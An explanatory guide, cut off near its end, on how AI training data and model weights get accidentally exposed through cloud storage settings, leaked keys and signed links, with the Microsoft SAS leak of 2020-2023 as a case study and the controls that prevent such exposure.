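# Preventing accidental public exposure of AI training data and models

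## How private AI data becomes public

AI developers keep much of what they make in cloud storage, including training datasets, trained models, training logs and backups. These files can be requested over the web, and permissions set by the developer determine whether a stranger can get them. Accidental public exposure happens when an organization's own setting, link or upload lets outsiders read, and sometimes change, files it meant to keep private, without anyone having to break in. It happened at Anthropic in March 2026 and at Microsoft from 2020 to 2023. Microsoft's exposure came from a single link that gave too much access, according to *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, by the cloud security company Wiz. Deliberate theft is a separate subject, though a thief can use the same openings.

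### Object storage and who may read it

Most of this material sits in object storage, which holds files of any size and gives each one a web address. The best-known services are Amazon S3, Azure Blob Storage and Google Cloud Storage. *What is Amazon S3?*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, defines an object as a file and the metadata that describes it. Each object is stored in a bucket, a named unit that can hold any number of objects. The address includes the names of both the bucket and the object. Azure calls its buckets containers.

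Every bucket belongs to a cloud account, the administrative unit that owns resources and permissions, such as an AWS account, a Google Cloud project or an Azure subscription. On AWS, only the bucket's owner can attach a bucket policy, which sets who can do what with the objects inside. Azure adds a layer between the subscription and the bucket, called the storage account, which groups many buckets under one pair of secret keys. S3 buckets start out private, so an exposure on S3 happens only when someone with authority over the bucket explicitly grants access, usually for a reason they thought was good.

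A storage service can allow a request in two ways. It can allow it anonymously, with no credential at all, because the owner has opened the file to everyone. Or it can allow it because the request carries a credential. Microsoft's Azure documentation describes several kinds, of which three matter most here:

- An identity, which a person or program proves by signing in through Microsoft's directory service, Entra ID.
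- An account key, a long-lived secret. Anyone who has it can reach all the data in the storage account and can create signed links to that data.
- A signed link, a web address with a cryptographic signature attached. The link states what its holder may do and for how long. Azure's name for it is a shared access signature, or SAS; AWS says presigned URL and Google signed URL.

An identity belongs to someone, and an administrator can withdraw its permissions. Keys and links work for anyone who has them, so a copy pasted into the wrong place gives whoever finds it the same access as the original.

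Anonymous access on Azure is read-only. On AWS, a bucket policy specifies both who has access and what they can do, so a careless policy can also let everyone write to the bucket.

Obscure names and encryption at rest do little to prevent these exposures. An unusual name does not restrict access to an open bucket, and attackers may still find it. In an October 2025 account of attacks on Blob Storage, Microsoft describes tools that probe for valid storage addresses, language models that generate plausible bucket names, and indexes that list tens of thousands of publicly exposed buckets. Azure encrypts everything it stores, and customers cannot turn this off, but it decrypts the file for any request it accepts, including an anonymous one.

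### What AI developers keep there

*Supercharging OpenAI Training with Azure Blob Storage*, by two Microsoft storage managers, Vallery and Devaraju (2024), shows the whole training pipeline on top of one layer of object storage. That layer holds raw, cleaned and prepared training data, as well as the base model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It also holds checkpoints, copies of the model's state saved during training so that a run can resume after a hardware failure. Microsoft's *OpenAI transforms AI model development with Azure Blob Storage* (2025) adds that OpenAI wrote a checkpoint every several minutes and also stored user content and AI-generated content in the same service.

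Larger storage accounts increase the damage a leaked account key can do, because the key opens everything in the account. Under Azure's older limits, an exabyte (1,000 petabytes) of data had to be split across ten accounts of 100 petabytes each, and staff had to track which file was where. OpenAI can now hold an exabyte in one account, which is much easier to run, but one leaked key could expose as much data as ten keys could before. To protect the data, OpenAI also assigns access by role and adds its own encryption on top of Azure's. Vallery and Devaraju call private endpoints critical for AI training because the datasets and weights are private. These endpoints make storage reachable only from chosen virtual networks.

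Smaller teams tend to end up with different kinds of files in the same storage without planning it. According to Microsoft's documentation, each workspace in Azure Machine Learning, a service for building and training models, has a default storage account that holds uploaded data, code snapshots, metrics and models. The account also stores job logs and Jupyter notebooks (documents that mix code, results and comments), according to Microsoft's *What is an Azure Machine Learning workspace?* Sometimes the stored files have nothing to do with training. The files that Wiz found at Microsoft included backups of two employees' workstations, which contained passwords.

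The weights may be the most valuable item on the list, but a storage service treats them like any other files. Hugging Face's *Command Line Interface (CLI)*, a guide from the company that runs the largest public site for sharing models, lists the contents of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The weights are a single 548-megabyte file, with further copies in other formats, and one short command downloads them. Larger models are split into many files, which the same command downloads. A copy works as well as the original and remains usable after the original is deleted.

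Copying data at scale does not require a large disk on the machine that starts the copy. In the procedure that Vallery and Devaraju outline for moving data between sites, a program creates a signed link to each source object and sends it to the destination cluster, which pulls the data directly from the source cluster. Developers use this to move datasets to wherever they have free processors, but an outsider with a working link could use it too.

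### Four routes to exposure

*Somebody sets storage to allow anonymous access.* For example, an engineer might make a bucket of checkpoints public so that a university collaborator can fetch one, and then forget to close it. Datadog's *Public Azure Storage container* explains that a bucket on Azure is public only if its own access level allows it and its storage account does not block it. This mistake is the easiest of the four to look for because it is visible in the configuration.

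*The storage stays private, but a key or signed link leaks.* For example, a researcher might publish a notebook on a code-sharing site without removing the account key. Wiz points out that a storage account can seem completely private on inspection while a link to it circulates. Microsoft says attackers find such credentials in source code repositories and configuration files, including their version histories, so removing a key from the current version of a file is not enough. When a team connects Azure Machine Learning to storage with a key or signed link, anyone with read access to the workspace can retrieve that credential, which increases the number of people who could leak it.

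*A deliberate release includes more than intended.* For example, a team might publish a folder of benchmark results without noticing that a subfolder holds an unreleased model. The folder is meant to be public, so the error is in its contents rather than its access setting. A rule against public buckets would either block the legitimate files too or exempt the whole folder, including the model. This route can overlap with a leaked link, as it did at Microsoft, where staff meant to share some models but published a link that gave access to the entire storage account.

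*An outside service makes uploads public by default.* A contractor might upload a fine-tuned model to a sharing site with one command and learn a week later that anyone could have downloaded it. Hugging Face's upload command, for example, creates the destination repository if none exists, and the user has to add an option to make it private. In an older thread on the company's forum, *Save model to private by default via push_to_hub()*, a user noticed that a model pushed from a notebook had become public because they had not set the parameter that would have kept it private.

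Such services have since expanded into storing developers' internal work. Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets* offers object storage for training checkpoints, logs, rolling backups and the working memory of AI agents, which developers rarely intend to publish. The web form asks the creator to choose public or private. For the command line, Hugging Face's *Buckets* again presents private as an extra option, and its sample bucket record has the private setting as false. Hugging Face mentions the risk of members "inadvertently publishing confidential information" when it describes its enterprise controls.

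### When strangers can write as well as read

Outsiders can copy any files that are exposed with read access. If they also have write access, they can delete or overwrite files, or add mislabelled examples to a training dataset to skew what the model learns. Microsoft's account of attacks on Blob Storage describes all three. Replacing a model file is the most direct danger, because some model files run code when they are loaded.

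The cause is pickle, a format that the programming language Python uses to save objects to disk. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that saving an object turns it into a sequence of small instructions, which Python carries out to rebuild the object when it loads the file. These instructions can call other code, so whoever controls the file can make the loading machine run commands of their choice, even before anyone uses the model.

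With a writable bucket, the attack takes few steps:

1. The attacker finds a link or setting that permits writing.
2. They overwrite a model file with one that contains the same weights and a few added instructions.
3. A researcher or an automated job loads the file, as it does every day.
4. The added instructions run with whatever permissions that machine has, which may include access to storage that was never exposed.

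Pickle is hard to avoid. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes it as the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, and Vallery and Devaraju's 2024 slides list it as the checkpoint format in OpenAI's training. *PickleFuzzer* cites an estimate that 80% of openly shared models relied on it in 2023, and a count showing that monthly downloads from pickle model repositories on Hugging Face rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion over the two years to March 2025. The security company Rapid7 has found the attack in use. Its report *From .pth to p0wned*, updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that ran system commands when loaded.

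Defences against malicious model files leave gaps. Hugging Face runs several scanners, warns users about suspicious files, and developed safetensors, an alternative format for weights. *PickleBall* (2025) found existing defences either insecure or unusable for a substantial share of popular pickle models. Its own method, which restricts what a file may do while loading, stopped every known attack in the test and still loaded most harmless models. *DITTO* (October 2026), a scanner for the same problem, assumes that a user downloads an unverified model from a public site.

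A writable bucket is more dangerous than a malicious model shared by a stranger, because people have some reason to be careful with a stranger's files but very little when they load last night's checkpoint from their own storage or a model from a well-known company's official link. Wiz made this point about the Microsoft link, which granted full control over model files that the public had instructions to download and run. A safer file format would not remove the risk, since an attacker with write access could still alter the weights and so change how the model behaves.

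Whether the owner can recover overwritten or deleted files depends on the service. S3 can keep earlier versions of an object if the owner turns that feature on, and Azure has a similar option. Hugging Face's buckets don't keep earlier versions, so a new file replaces the old one and deletion is permanent.

### Prevention, detection and containment

Controls can prevent these mistakes, detect them afterwards, or contain the damage. With prevention, an engineer who tries to make a bucket public gets an error. AWS's directory buckets, a specialized high-speed type, are an extreme case because public access is off and no setting can turn it on. Containment means arranging storage so that each mistake that gets through exposes little.

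The value of detection depends on what leaked. If a scanner finds an account key an hour after it leaked and no one has used it, replacing the key solves the problem. But if someone copied a checkpoint from a storage bucket that was open for an hour, closing the bucket only stops later downloads. Prevention and containment therefore matter more for weights and private datasets, and fast detection matters a great deal when they fail.

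Five controls cover most of this ground. The table shows where each one acts.

| Control | What it does | Route it addresses | How it helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organization-wide public-access block | Overrides any grant of anonymous access, whatever the bucket's own permissions | Anonymous access | Prevention |
| Limits on account keys and signed links | Turns off account keys; makes links narrow and short-lived | Leaked key or link | Prevention and containment |
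| Secret scanning | Searches code, files and their history for leaked credentials | Leaked key or link | Detection; prevention if it stops the credential before it enters a shared repository |
| Cloud security posture management (CSPM) | Lists cloud resources and checks their settings against rules | Anonymous access; storage that still accepts account keys | Detection |
| Publication accounts | Hold only files cleared for release, apart from everything else | Release that carries too much | Containment |

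Some of these measures help with problems in other rows too. Wiz recommends separate storage accounts for outside sharing so that an over-broad link would open only files already meant for outsiders. This helps against bad links as much as against careless releases.

The table has no row for uploads to outside services because a cloud provider's settings apply only to its own platform. For these uploads, developers depend on the controls the outside service offers. Hugging Face's *Advanced Security* lets organizations on its paid team and enterprise plans make new repositories private by default, or allow only private ones unless an administrator changes a repository's visibility. The private default does not change existing repositories, and an organization's settings do not apply to what employees upload under personal accounts.

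## Blocking public access across a whole organization

A public-access block returns an error to any stranger who requests a file, even if an engineer has tried to open the bucket to everyone. AWS introduced its block in 2018. The year before, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access*, it had tried labeling public buckets in its web console. Microsoft added an equivalent switch to Azure in 2020, and Google Cloud calls its version public access prevention.

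The three differ in who can turn the block off and in how they treat storage created before it. Both differences matter at an AI developer, where a research team may have full control of its own buckets, some of which may be years old.

### The four settings on Amazon S3

S3 has two mechanisms for granting access. One is the policy, which the owner attaches to a bucket or to an access point (a separately named entrance to a bucket). The other is the access control list, or ACL, an older and simpler list of permissions that can also sit on a single object. AWS's *Blocking public access to your Amazon S3 storage* defines four settings, two for each mechanism:

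| | Refuses new public grants | Cancels the effect of existing public grants |
|---|---|---|
| ACLs | BlockPublicAcls | IgnorePublicAcls |
| Policies | BlockPublicPolicy | RestrictPublicBuckets |

When BlockPublicAcls is on, S3 rejects any attempt to set a public ACL, including an upload that carries one. This can break an old program that attaches a public ACL to everything it saves. With only IgnorePublicAcls on, the program's uploads succeed and the ACLs stay on the objects, but S3 ignores them when it handles requests.

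BlockPublicPolicy makes S3 reject a new policy that would allow public access. If the setting covers only one bucket, anyone allowed to edit that bucket's policy could use it to give themselves permission to change the bucket's block settings, and then turn the block off. AWS therefore recommends applying the setting to the whole account.

The RestrictPublicBuckets setting limits access to buckets that already have a public policy. S3 leaves the policy in place but allows access only to AWS services and authorized users in the bucket owner's account.

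None of the four settings deletes an existing public ACL or policy, so the bucket becomes public again if someone removes the block. An auditor could easily overlook this because a request for a bucket's ACL returns only the permissions currently in force, which exclude any public ACL that the block is overriding.

### How S3 decides that a grant is public

All four settings depend on what counts as "public." An ACL is public if it gives any permission to either of two groups that AWS defines: AllUsers (everyone on the internet) or AuthenticatedUsers (everyone with an AWS account, at any company).

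Policies are harder to judge because they can combine many rules and conditions. S3 treats a policy as public unless every grant depends on fixed values, such as a named account, a particular private network or a limited range of internet addresses. A policy open to any private network whose identifier starts with "vpc-" is public, since all of them start that way. If the engineer specifies one complete identifier instead, S3 no longer treats the policy as public.

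A system called Zelkova makes this judgement by automated reasoning. It translates the policy into logical formulas and works out which requests could satisfy them, which is more reliable than trying a sample of requests. The test is cautious in places. For example, if a policy grants everyone an action that S3 doesn't support, S3 still treats the policy as public, because it might support the action one day.

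S3 is more lenient about address ranges. It treats a range as public only if it is broader than a /8, so a policy that admits one full /8, about 16.8 million addresses, still counts as non-public. If the range belongs to a large cloud provider, it could include machines that anyone can rent.

A single public rule makes the whole policy public. AWS gives the example of a policy that grants access to CloudTrail (Amazon's logging service), to a second AWS account, and to everyone. With RestrictPublicBuckets on, S3 blocks the second account along with the public, and the account regains access once someone deletes the public rule. If the second account belonged to a data-labelling contractor, the contractor's work would stop, which would also alert the owner to the mistake.

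### From one bucket to every account

An administrator can apply S3 Block Public Access settings to an access point, a bucket or a whole account. If the settings at these levels differ, S3 applies the most restrictive combination, so a bucket's settings can add to the account's restrictions but can't remove them. Account settings apply to buckets in every region, but they don't take effect everywhere at the same time. Administrators can't apply the settings to individual objects or change an access point's settings after creating it.

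The account's own administrators could still turn the block off, and large organizations have many accounts and many such administrators. Until late 2025, a central security team that wanted to prevent this had to turn the block on in each account and then lock it with a service control policy, an organization-wide limit on what accounts may do. AWS's *Amazon S3 Block Public Access now supports organization-level enforcement* (2025) announced a simpler method on 26 November. The team can now attach one policy to the whole organization, a group of accounts or selected accounts.

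The organization policy can turn on the four settings only as a group. According to AWS's *Amazon S3 policies*, accounts that join the organization inherit the policy automatically, and account owners cannot change the settings while it applies. AWS suggests exempting accounts that need public buckets, or moving all public buckets into dedicated accounts.

If a central administrator detaches the policy, each account goes back to its previous settings. The policy blocks public access without removing the old grants, so detaching it could reopen many forgotten public buckets at once, unless they have their own blocks. Anyone who controls the organization's management account can detach the policy, so that account needs strong protection. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026), a study of thousands of organizations that use the company's monitoring products, found that 14% ran virtual machines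 in their management account, up from 9% in 2025. An attacker who breaks into one of those machines could compromise the entire organization.

### One mistaken policy, followed through

Suppose a researcher wants to share a dataset with a university and attaches a policy to its bucket that lets everyone read every object.

If the block is off for the bucket, the account and the organization, S3 accepts the policy. When a stranger then requests one of the files without a credential, S3 finds no block at any level, reads the policy and sends the file.

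If the block is on only for the bucket, S3 rejects the policy and the researcher sees an error. Many people would then ask for advice, but a researcher who has permission to change the bucket's block settings can turn them off, attach the policy again and make the bucket public. A bucket-level block therefore protects against carelessness, but much less against someone in a hurry who has permission to remove it.

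With the block on for the organization, S3 rejects the policy as before, and turning off the bucket's settings doesn't change that. The account's administrator can't override the block either. If the researcher attached the policy before the organization turned on the block, the policy stays in place, but S3 refuses the stranger's request.

The researcher still has a dataset to share. They could ask the central team for an exemption, or name the university's AWS account in the policy, which S3 does not count as public. They could also create a signed link, which is quicker and is not blocked.

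### Google Cloud and its two states

Google Cloud has two names for the public, allUsers (anyone) and allAuthenticatedUsers (anyone signed in to a Google account). When public access prevention applies to a bucket, requests to add either name to its permissions fail with the error "412 Precondition Failed". According to Google Cloud, anyone relying on an older public grant gets error 401 or 403. As on AWS, the old grant remains and takes effect again if the prevention ends.

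Each bucket's public access prevention setting is either "enforced" or "inherited." If it is enforced, prevention applies to the bucket whatever the organization's settings. If it is inherited, Google Cloud checks for a setting on the bucket's project, then on the folder above it, then on the organization, and follows the first one it finds. If it finds none, prevention does not apply. There is no "off" setting, so someone who manages only the bucket cannot exempt it from a rule set higher up.

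AWS applies the strictest setting, whereas a Google Cloud bucket that inherits its setting takes the nearest one, so a project set to "false" overrides an organization set to "true". Google recommends this as the way to make exceptions for public websites. Only someone with a role that administers organization policies can change the value, so the protection depends on how well the organization controls who holds that role. A team can mark its most valuable buckets "enforced", which keeps them protected even if someone later turns off prevention for the project or organization. Projects that belong to no organization have only the bucket-level setting.

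Changes can take up to 10 minutes to apply, and internet caches may also keep copies of a formerly public file for an hour by default. These delays are long enough for someone to download a model. The 548-megabyte GPT-2 weights would take less than a minute on a 100-megabit connection.

The owner may also be unable to find out who downloaded the files. Google's audit logs do not record access to public objects, although usage logs, a separate feature, can if the owner has set them up.

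### Azure and its storage-account switch

Azure blocks public access through a storage account property named AllowBlobPublicAccess. Microsoft explains that when this property is set to false, every request to the storage account needs authorization, whatever the individual buckets permit. According to Microsoft's *Configure anonymous read access for containers and blobs*, users can make a bucket public only if the storage account allows it, so with the property set to false, our researcher's attempt would fail on Azure too.

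The switch covers one storage account, and a large organization may have hundreds. To cover them all, administrators use Azure Policy, a service that checks resources against rules. Microsoft's *Azure Policy built-in definitions for Azure Storage* lists a ready-made rule against anonymous access. The rule can run in "audit" or "deny" mode or be disabled.

In audit mode, Azure lists the storage accounts that break the rule but leaves them open. In deny mode, it refuses any request to create or update a storage account in a way that breaks the rule. Even then, an account that already allows anonymous access keeps doing so until someone changes it, so an organization that turns on the rule must also review its existing accounts. Amazon's organization policy is stronger here because it overrides existing settings immediately.

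### What new and old storage start with

An organization that has never touched any of these controls depends on the provider's defaults, which have become stricter since 2023.

| Provider | Default for new storage | What older storage keeps |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Since April 2023, every new bucket has the block on and ACLs off | Its existing settings |
| Azure | Since late 2023, new storage accounts refuse anonymous access | Its existing settings |
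| Google Cloud | Public access prevention is not among the defaults for new organizations | Its existing settings |

Buckets created through Amazon's web console have had public access blocked by default since 2018. In April 2023, Amazon extended this default to buckets created in other ways, such as by the scripts that automated training pipelines tend to use.

Under Azure's older default, every bucket started out private, but the storage account allowed users to make any of them public (Microsoft, *Choose to allow or disallow blob public access on Azure Storage accounts*). Chakraborti (2023) announced in *Azure Storage updating some default security settings on new accounts* that the default would change to "disallow". The change took effect in September 2023 for storage accounts created in Azure's web portal and in November for those created with other tools. Customers can opt a whole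 subscription out of the new default, so reviewers should check for that opt-out before assuming that a newer account blocks public access.

Google Cloud applies a set of security rules to every organization created since 3 May 2024, but its list of these rules doesn't include public access prevention. One rule limits sharing to identities in the organization's own domain, which probably stops many public grants indirectly, and another removes per-object ACLs. Organizations that existed before the change don't get these rules automatically, according to *Introducing stronger default Org Policies for our customers* (De Burgh and Kapoor, 2024). A developer who wants public access prevention has to turn it on.

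### What the block leaves open

A public-access block applies only to access granted to everyone, so it doesn't stop requests that carry a valid credential, as signed links do. Google Cloud says that public access prevention does not affect its signed URLs. On Azure, Datadog's *Azure storage account blob public access should be disabled for storage accounts* recommends signed links as one of two ways to share files once anonymous access is off. Amazon's block works on public ACLs and policies, and a presigned URL needs neither, because S3 treats the request as coming from whoever signed it. Turning off anonymous access would therefore not have prevented the exposure that Wiz found at Microsoft.

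Leaked keys get past the block for the same reason. S3 treats a thief with an employee's key as an authorized user of the owner's account, and even RestrictPublicBuckets lets such users in. This is a large gap. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2024) found that most confirmed cloud incidents among its customers began with a compromised identity, such as a stolen password or access key.

A less obvious risk comes from content delivery networks, which are groups of servers that fetch files from a bucket and deliver them to the public. The bucket can stay private because the network reads it with its own permission. Google Cloud confirms that public access prevention does not block this arrangement. AWS does not count a policy as public if it grants access to a named Amazon service, and Amazon's delivery network, CloudFront, can read a bucket this way. Datadog recommends delivery networks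 for website files because they are usually cheaper and more efficient than a public bucket. But if an engineer connects the network to the wrong bucket, or a colleague later saves training data in the intended one, the public can download those files even though the bucket passes every test for public access.

Policies can also name outside accounts. S3 treats such a policy as non-public even if it shares an entire dataset, so the block does not catch a mistyped account number or access left over from a partnership that has ended. A separate AWS tool, IAM Access Analyzer, alerts owners to buckets shared outside the organization. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, recommends a resource control policy, an organization-wide rule on who may reach the organization's storage. The sample rule refuses reads by anyone outside the organization,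 including named accounts, so an organization that shares data with partners would have to add exceptions.

The block covers only object storage. Amazon's settings, for example, apply only to S3, so a database that a team installs on a virtual machine depends on firewall rules instead. In autumn 2023, Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* found that 7% of virtual machines on AWS, 3% on Azure and 13% on Google Cloud accepted some traffic from the internet. Most of this was ordinary web traffic, but the exposed machines also included databases such as MongoDB and Elasticsearch. A developer who keeps training logs or users' conversations in one of these databases could expose them even with public access blocked on every bucket.

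### Why coverage rose faster than public buckets disappeared

The best annual figures on adoption come from Datadog, which examines its own customers' settings. Its *State of AWS Security* (2022) drew on more than 600 organizations, and later editions on thousands.

| Year | S3 buckets with a block | Public S3 buckets | Azure buckets with a block | Public Azure buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 52% | – | – | – |
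| 2023 | 72% | 1.5% | 21% | 5% |
| 2024 | 79% | 1.48% | 42% | 2.6% |
| 2025 | levelling off | – | 58% | 1.3% |

The 2024 edition revised the 2023 figure from 72% to 73%. The Azure figures for 2025 come from Datadog Security Labs (2025). Tafani-Dereeper describes adoption of public-access blocks in 2025 as "plateauing", which presumably refers to S3, since Azure coverage rose by 16 percentage points that year. The November 2026 edition does not report coverage or public buckets.

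These figures probably understate the problem. Datadog's customers pay for monitoring and are likely to be more careful than average, as Datadog acknowledged in 2023. Datadog also counts an S3 bucket as public only if its policy lets everyone read all the objects, which leaves out buckets opened through ACLs and buckets whose policies open only a single folder. It also excludes buckets set up as websites, on the reasonable assumption that their owners meant them to be public.

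From 2023 to 2024, the share of S3 buckets without a public access block fell from 27% to 21%, but the share of all buckets that were public stayed close to 1.5%. If blocks had spread evenly across public and private buckets, that share should have fallen to about 1.2%. Among buckets that still had no block, the public share rose from about 5.6% to 7%.

One explanation is that many of the remaining public buckets are public on purpose. They might hold open datasets, software downloads or images for a web page. Their owners have a reason to leave the block off, while other owners lose nothing by turning it on. AWS and Google Cloud both tell customers to check which applications depend on public access before turning on a block, and an owner who finds such an application may well decide to leave the block off.

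The new default probably contributed too. Since April 2023, AWS has blocked public access to new S3 buckets by default, which raises coverage without closing any bucket that was already open. But a growing number of private buckets would, on its own, also have lowered the public share. That share held steady, so either people were still opening new buckets, which now requires turning off the block first, or the mix of customers in Datadog's sample had changed. The published figures are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

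On Azure, the public share fell from 5% to 1.3% in two years, faster than the spread of the block would predict. Datadog credits Microsoft's new default for the rise in coverage. Azure may also have had more accidental exposure left to fix, because Amazon's console had been turning on the block for new buckets since 2018. Neither series measures how many leaks the blocks prevented. That would require counting the public grants that providers refused and working out which would have exposed private files.

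Deliberately public storage still carries risk, because people add files to it later. The security company Tenable found sensitive data in 9% of publicly accessible cloud storage in 2025, according to ITPro's *Tenable report shows that organizations are failing to configure storage effectively*. Some of that data was passwords and access keys, which could open other storage even if its public access is blocked.

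It is too early to say how many organizations have adopted Amazon's organization-wide policy, but Datadog's 2026 figures on a related control suggest that uptake may be slow. The policy requires AWS Organizations, a service that 96% of the organizations in the sample already use. Yet when they restrict storage to approved networks and identities, 47% do it through the policies of individual buckets, while only 2.3% use service control policies and 0.4% use resource control policies, both of which are set centrally.

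## Disabling account keys and limiting signed links

A public-access block does not stop requests that carry a valid key or signed link. An organization can reduce this risk by disabling account keys, limiting how long signed links last, and rejecting requests from unapproved networks even when their credentials are valid. These controls matter most on Azure, where an account key gives access to a whole storage account and can be used to sign links that last for decades. Microsoft's exposure from 2020 to 2023 came from such a link.

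### How a signed link works

A signed link carries its own terms of access. Microsoft's *Create an account SAS* lists the fields for the account SAS, the broadest of Azure's three types of signed link. Someone who wants to share files for one hour might fill them in like this:

| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Storage account | labmodels | Where the files are |
| Permissions | rl | Read and list |
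| Service | b | Blob Storage only |
| Resource types | co | Buckets and the objects in them |
| Start | 1 December 2026, 09:00 | When the link begins to work |
| Expiry | 1 December 2026, 10:00 | When it stops |
| IP range | (blank) | Any internet address |
| Protocol | https | Encrypted connections only |
| Version | 2022-11-02 | Which edition of Azure's rules applies |
| Encryption scope | (blank) | No special encryption for uploads |

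A program joins these values into one piece of text, in a fixed order with one value to a line, and leaves a blank line for each unused field. It then calculates a signature:

signature = HMAC-SHA256(account key, text)

HMAC-SHA256 is a keyed hash, a calculation that turns a text and a secret key into a 256-bit number. Anyone with both can compute the same number, but someone without the key has no practical way to find the number. The program creates the link by adding the fields and the signature to the end of the storage address.

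When someone opens the link, Azure checks it as follows:

1. It reads the fields from the link and rebuilds the text.
2. It calculates the hash again with its own copy of the account key.
3. If the result differs from the signature in the link, it refuses the request.
4. If they match, it checks that the link is still in date and that its terms allow the request.

The recipient can read every field, but if they change one, for example by editing the expiry to 2027, Azure calculates a different hash and refuses the request.

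The signed text of an account SAS includes the storage account's name but has no line for a bucket's name, so one for Blob Storage applies to every bucket in the account, regardless of its other fields. The other two types of SAS include the path of a particular bucket or file in their signed text.

### Why an account SAS leaves no record

Azure needs only the link and the key to check a signature, so it does not need to keep a list of the links people create. According to Wiz, when someone creates an account SAS in Azure's web portal, the browser downloads the account key and signs the link on the user's own computer. Azure does not log the signing, and the link does not exist as an object in the customer's account. Anyone who already has the key could sign links offline.

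An administrator therefore cannot look up how many links exist, who made them or what they open. Azure's logs can show links in use, including which key signed them, but someone has to turn on logging for each storage account and pay for it. Even then, links that nobody has used do not appear. Wiz also cites a Microsoft report that attackers who break into a storage account create links with broad permissions so they can get back in later.

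Cancelling an account SAS is also difficult. Azure has no entry for it that the owner can delete, so the owner has to replace the key that signed it, which makes the link fail Azure's check. Replacing the key also cancels every other link signed with it and cuts off every program that uses that key. A storage account has two keys, so an owner who doesn't know which one signed a leaked link has to replace both.

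Deleting the bucket that holds the files may not cancel a link either. WithSecure's *Delete and ReSAStore* found that an old link to a deleted bucket works on a new bucket with the same name until the link expires. A team that deletes and recreates a bucket called "checkpoints" could expose new files through a link it had forgotten.

### Three types of SAS

| | Account SAS | Service SAS | User delegation SAS |
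|---|---|---|---|
| Signed with | Account key | Account key | A temporary key that Azure issues to a signed-in identity |
| Widest reach in Blob Storage | Every bucket in the storage account | One bucket | One bucket |
| Maximum life | None by default | None by default | Seven days |
| How to revoke it | Replace the account key | Replace the account key, or change the stored access policy if the link uses one | Revoke the temporary key, or remove the signer's permissions |

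The user delegation SAS is the safest of the three because it depends on a person's or program's identity. Microsoft's *Create a user delegation SAS* explains that the creator signs in through Entra ID, requests a temporary key from Azure, and uses it to sign links. The key lasts at most seven days, and links signed with it stop working when it expires, even if their own expiry dates are later.

A user delegation SAS gives its holder only the permissions that the link specifies and its creator also has. If a researcher who can only read a bucket signs a link that offers read and write access, the recipient can only read. Azure also checks the creator's permissions when someone uses the link, so the link stops working if an administrator removes the researcher's role. However, Azure caches both the keys and the roles, so revocation may not take effect immediately.

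In January 2026, ellievail (2026), in *User delegation SAS for Azure Tables, Azure Files, and Azure Queues*, announced on Microsoft's storage blog that this type of link was generally available for those three services, though many older pages still describe it as available only for Blob Storage. The following month, ellievail (2026), in *Restrict usage of user delegation SAS to an Entra ID identity*, announced a preview of a link that works only for one named person or program, who must sign in to use it. A stranger could not use such a link if it leaked. The recipient can belong to another organization if the storage account's owner allows it, so a developer could use this kind of link to send a dataset to an outside evaluator. It would not work for a public download page, because the visitors have no common sign-in.

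### The Microsoft exposure

On 20 July 2020, someone at Microsoft's AI research division added an account SAS to a public GitHub repository. The repository, robust-models-transfer, offered code and models for image recognition, and its instructions included the link for downloading the models. The link was due to expire on 5 October 2021. According to Wiz's timeline, the expiry was extended on 6 October 2021 to 6 October 2051. Since the expiry is part of the signed text, the team must have signed a new link, and it could have chosen narrower terms then.

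The link gave full control of the entire storage account. Besides the models, Wiz found 38 terabytes of private data there, including backups of two employees' workstations. The backups held passwords to Microsoft services, secret keys, and more than 30,000 internal Teams messages from 359 employees.

Wiz found the repository while scanning the internet for misconfigured storage and reported it on 22 June 2023. Microsoft cancelled the link two days later and replaced it in the repository on 7 July, so the published download link did not work for 13 days. Microsoft finished its internal investigation on 16 August, and both companies published accounts on 18 September.

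Microsoft (2023) agrees with Wiz about the dates, the excessive permissions and the workstation backups. It adds that both employees had since left the company, that no customer data was exposed, and that no other internal services were at risk. It doesn't explain how that last claim fits with Wiz's finding of passwords to Microsoft services, though the passwords may have been out of date or useless without a second proof of identity. It also doesn't say whether anyone besides Wiz had used the link. Microsoft's own scanner had found the link earlier, but the finding was wrongly marked as a false alarm.

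The two companies disagree about the cause. Microsoft says there was "no security issue or vulnerability" in Azure Storage or the SAS feature, and that a researcher had included an over-permissive link by mistake. It advises treating links as secrets, giving them only the permissions they need, and setting them to expire within an hour. Wiz says the root cause was using account SAS links for sharing at all. It calls them unsafe for sharing outside an organization because nobody can track them centrally and there is no upper limit on how long they can last.

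Microsoft is right that the signature worked as designed. Nobody forged a link, and Azure gave access on the terms the researcher had signed. But Wiz better explains why the mistake lasted. One person could create a 30-year link to a whole storage account without anyone's approval, and administrators had no list of such links to check. Microsoft's advice to keep these links secret and short-lived also fits this case poorly, because a link on a public download page is not secret and has to last longer than an hour. Microsoft said it was working to harden the feature.

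Microsoft also made this mistake outside its research division. Trend Micro's *ZDI-23-1527 and ZDI-23-1528* describes over-permissive SAS links in the distribution of PC Manager, a Microsoft utility for Windows. An attacker could have used the links to replace the program that people downloaded.

### Turning off account keys

Each storage account has a property called AllowSharedKeyAccess. Unless someone sets it to false, Azure accepts account keys. Microsoft's *Prevent Shared Key authorization for an Azure Storage account* explains what happens after that:

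| Request carries | Result when the property is false |
|---|---|
| An account key | Refused |
| An account SAS | Refused |
| A service SAS | Refused |
| A user delegation SAS | Allowed |
| A signed-in identity with the right role | Allowed |
| No credential, for a bucket open to the public | Allowed |

The refusals apply to existing links, including those nobody knows about, so an owner can cancel every account SAS and service SAS at once without finding any of them. The last row shows that turning off the keys does not block anonymous access, so an organization also needs a public-access block.

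Turning off keys also lets an organization protect a storage account with Entra ID's Conditional Access, which can set extra conditions on sign-ins. Microsoft requires customers to turn keys off first. Otherwise, someone with a key could bypass the conditions by not signing in.

Disabling keys too early can stop a training pipeline, so Microsoft recommends finding out who uses them first. Azure's metrics count the requests made with keys and signed links (SAS), and its logs show the IP address and software behind each request. The metrics do not separate the three types of SAS, so the count includes user delegation links, which will keep working after the keys are disabled. A team should monitor requests long enough to catch occasional jobs, such as a monthly backup.

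To cover a whole organization, administrators can use Azure Policy, which has a ready-made rule for this setting. Microsoft's *Disable Shared Key authorization and enforce with Azure Policy* recommends this order:

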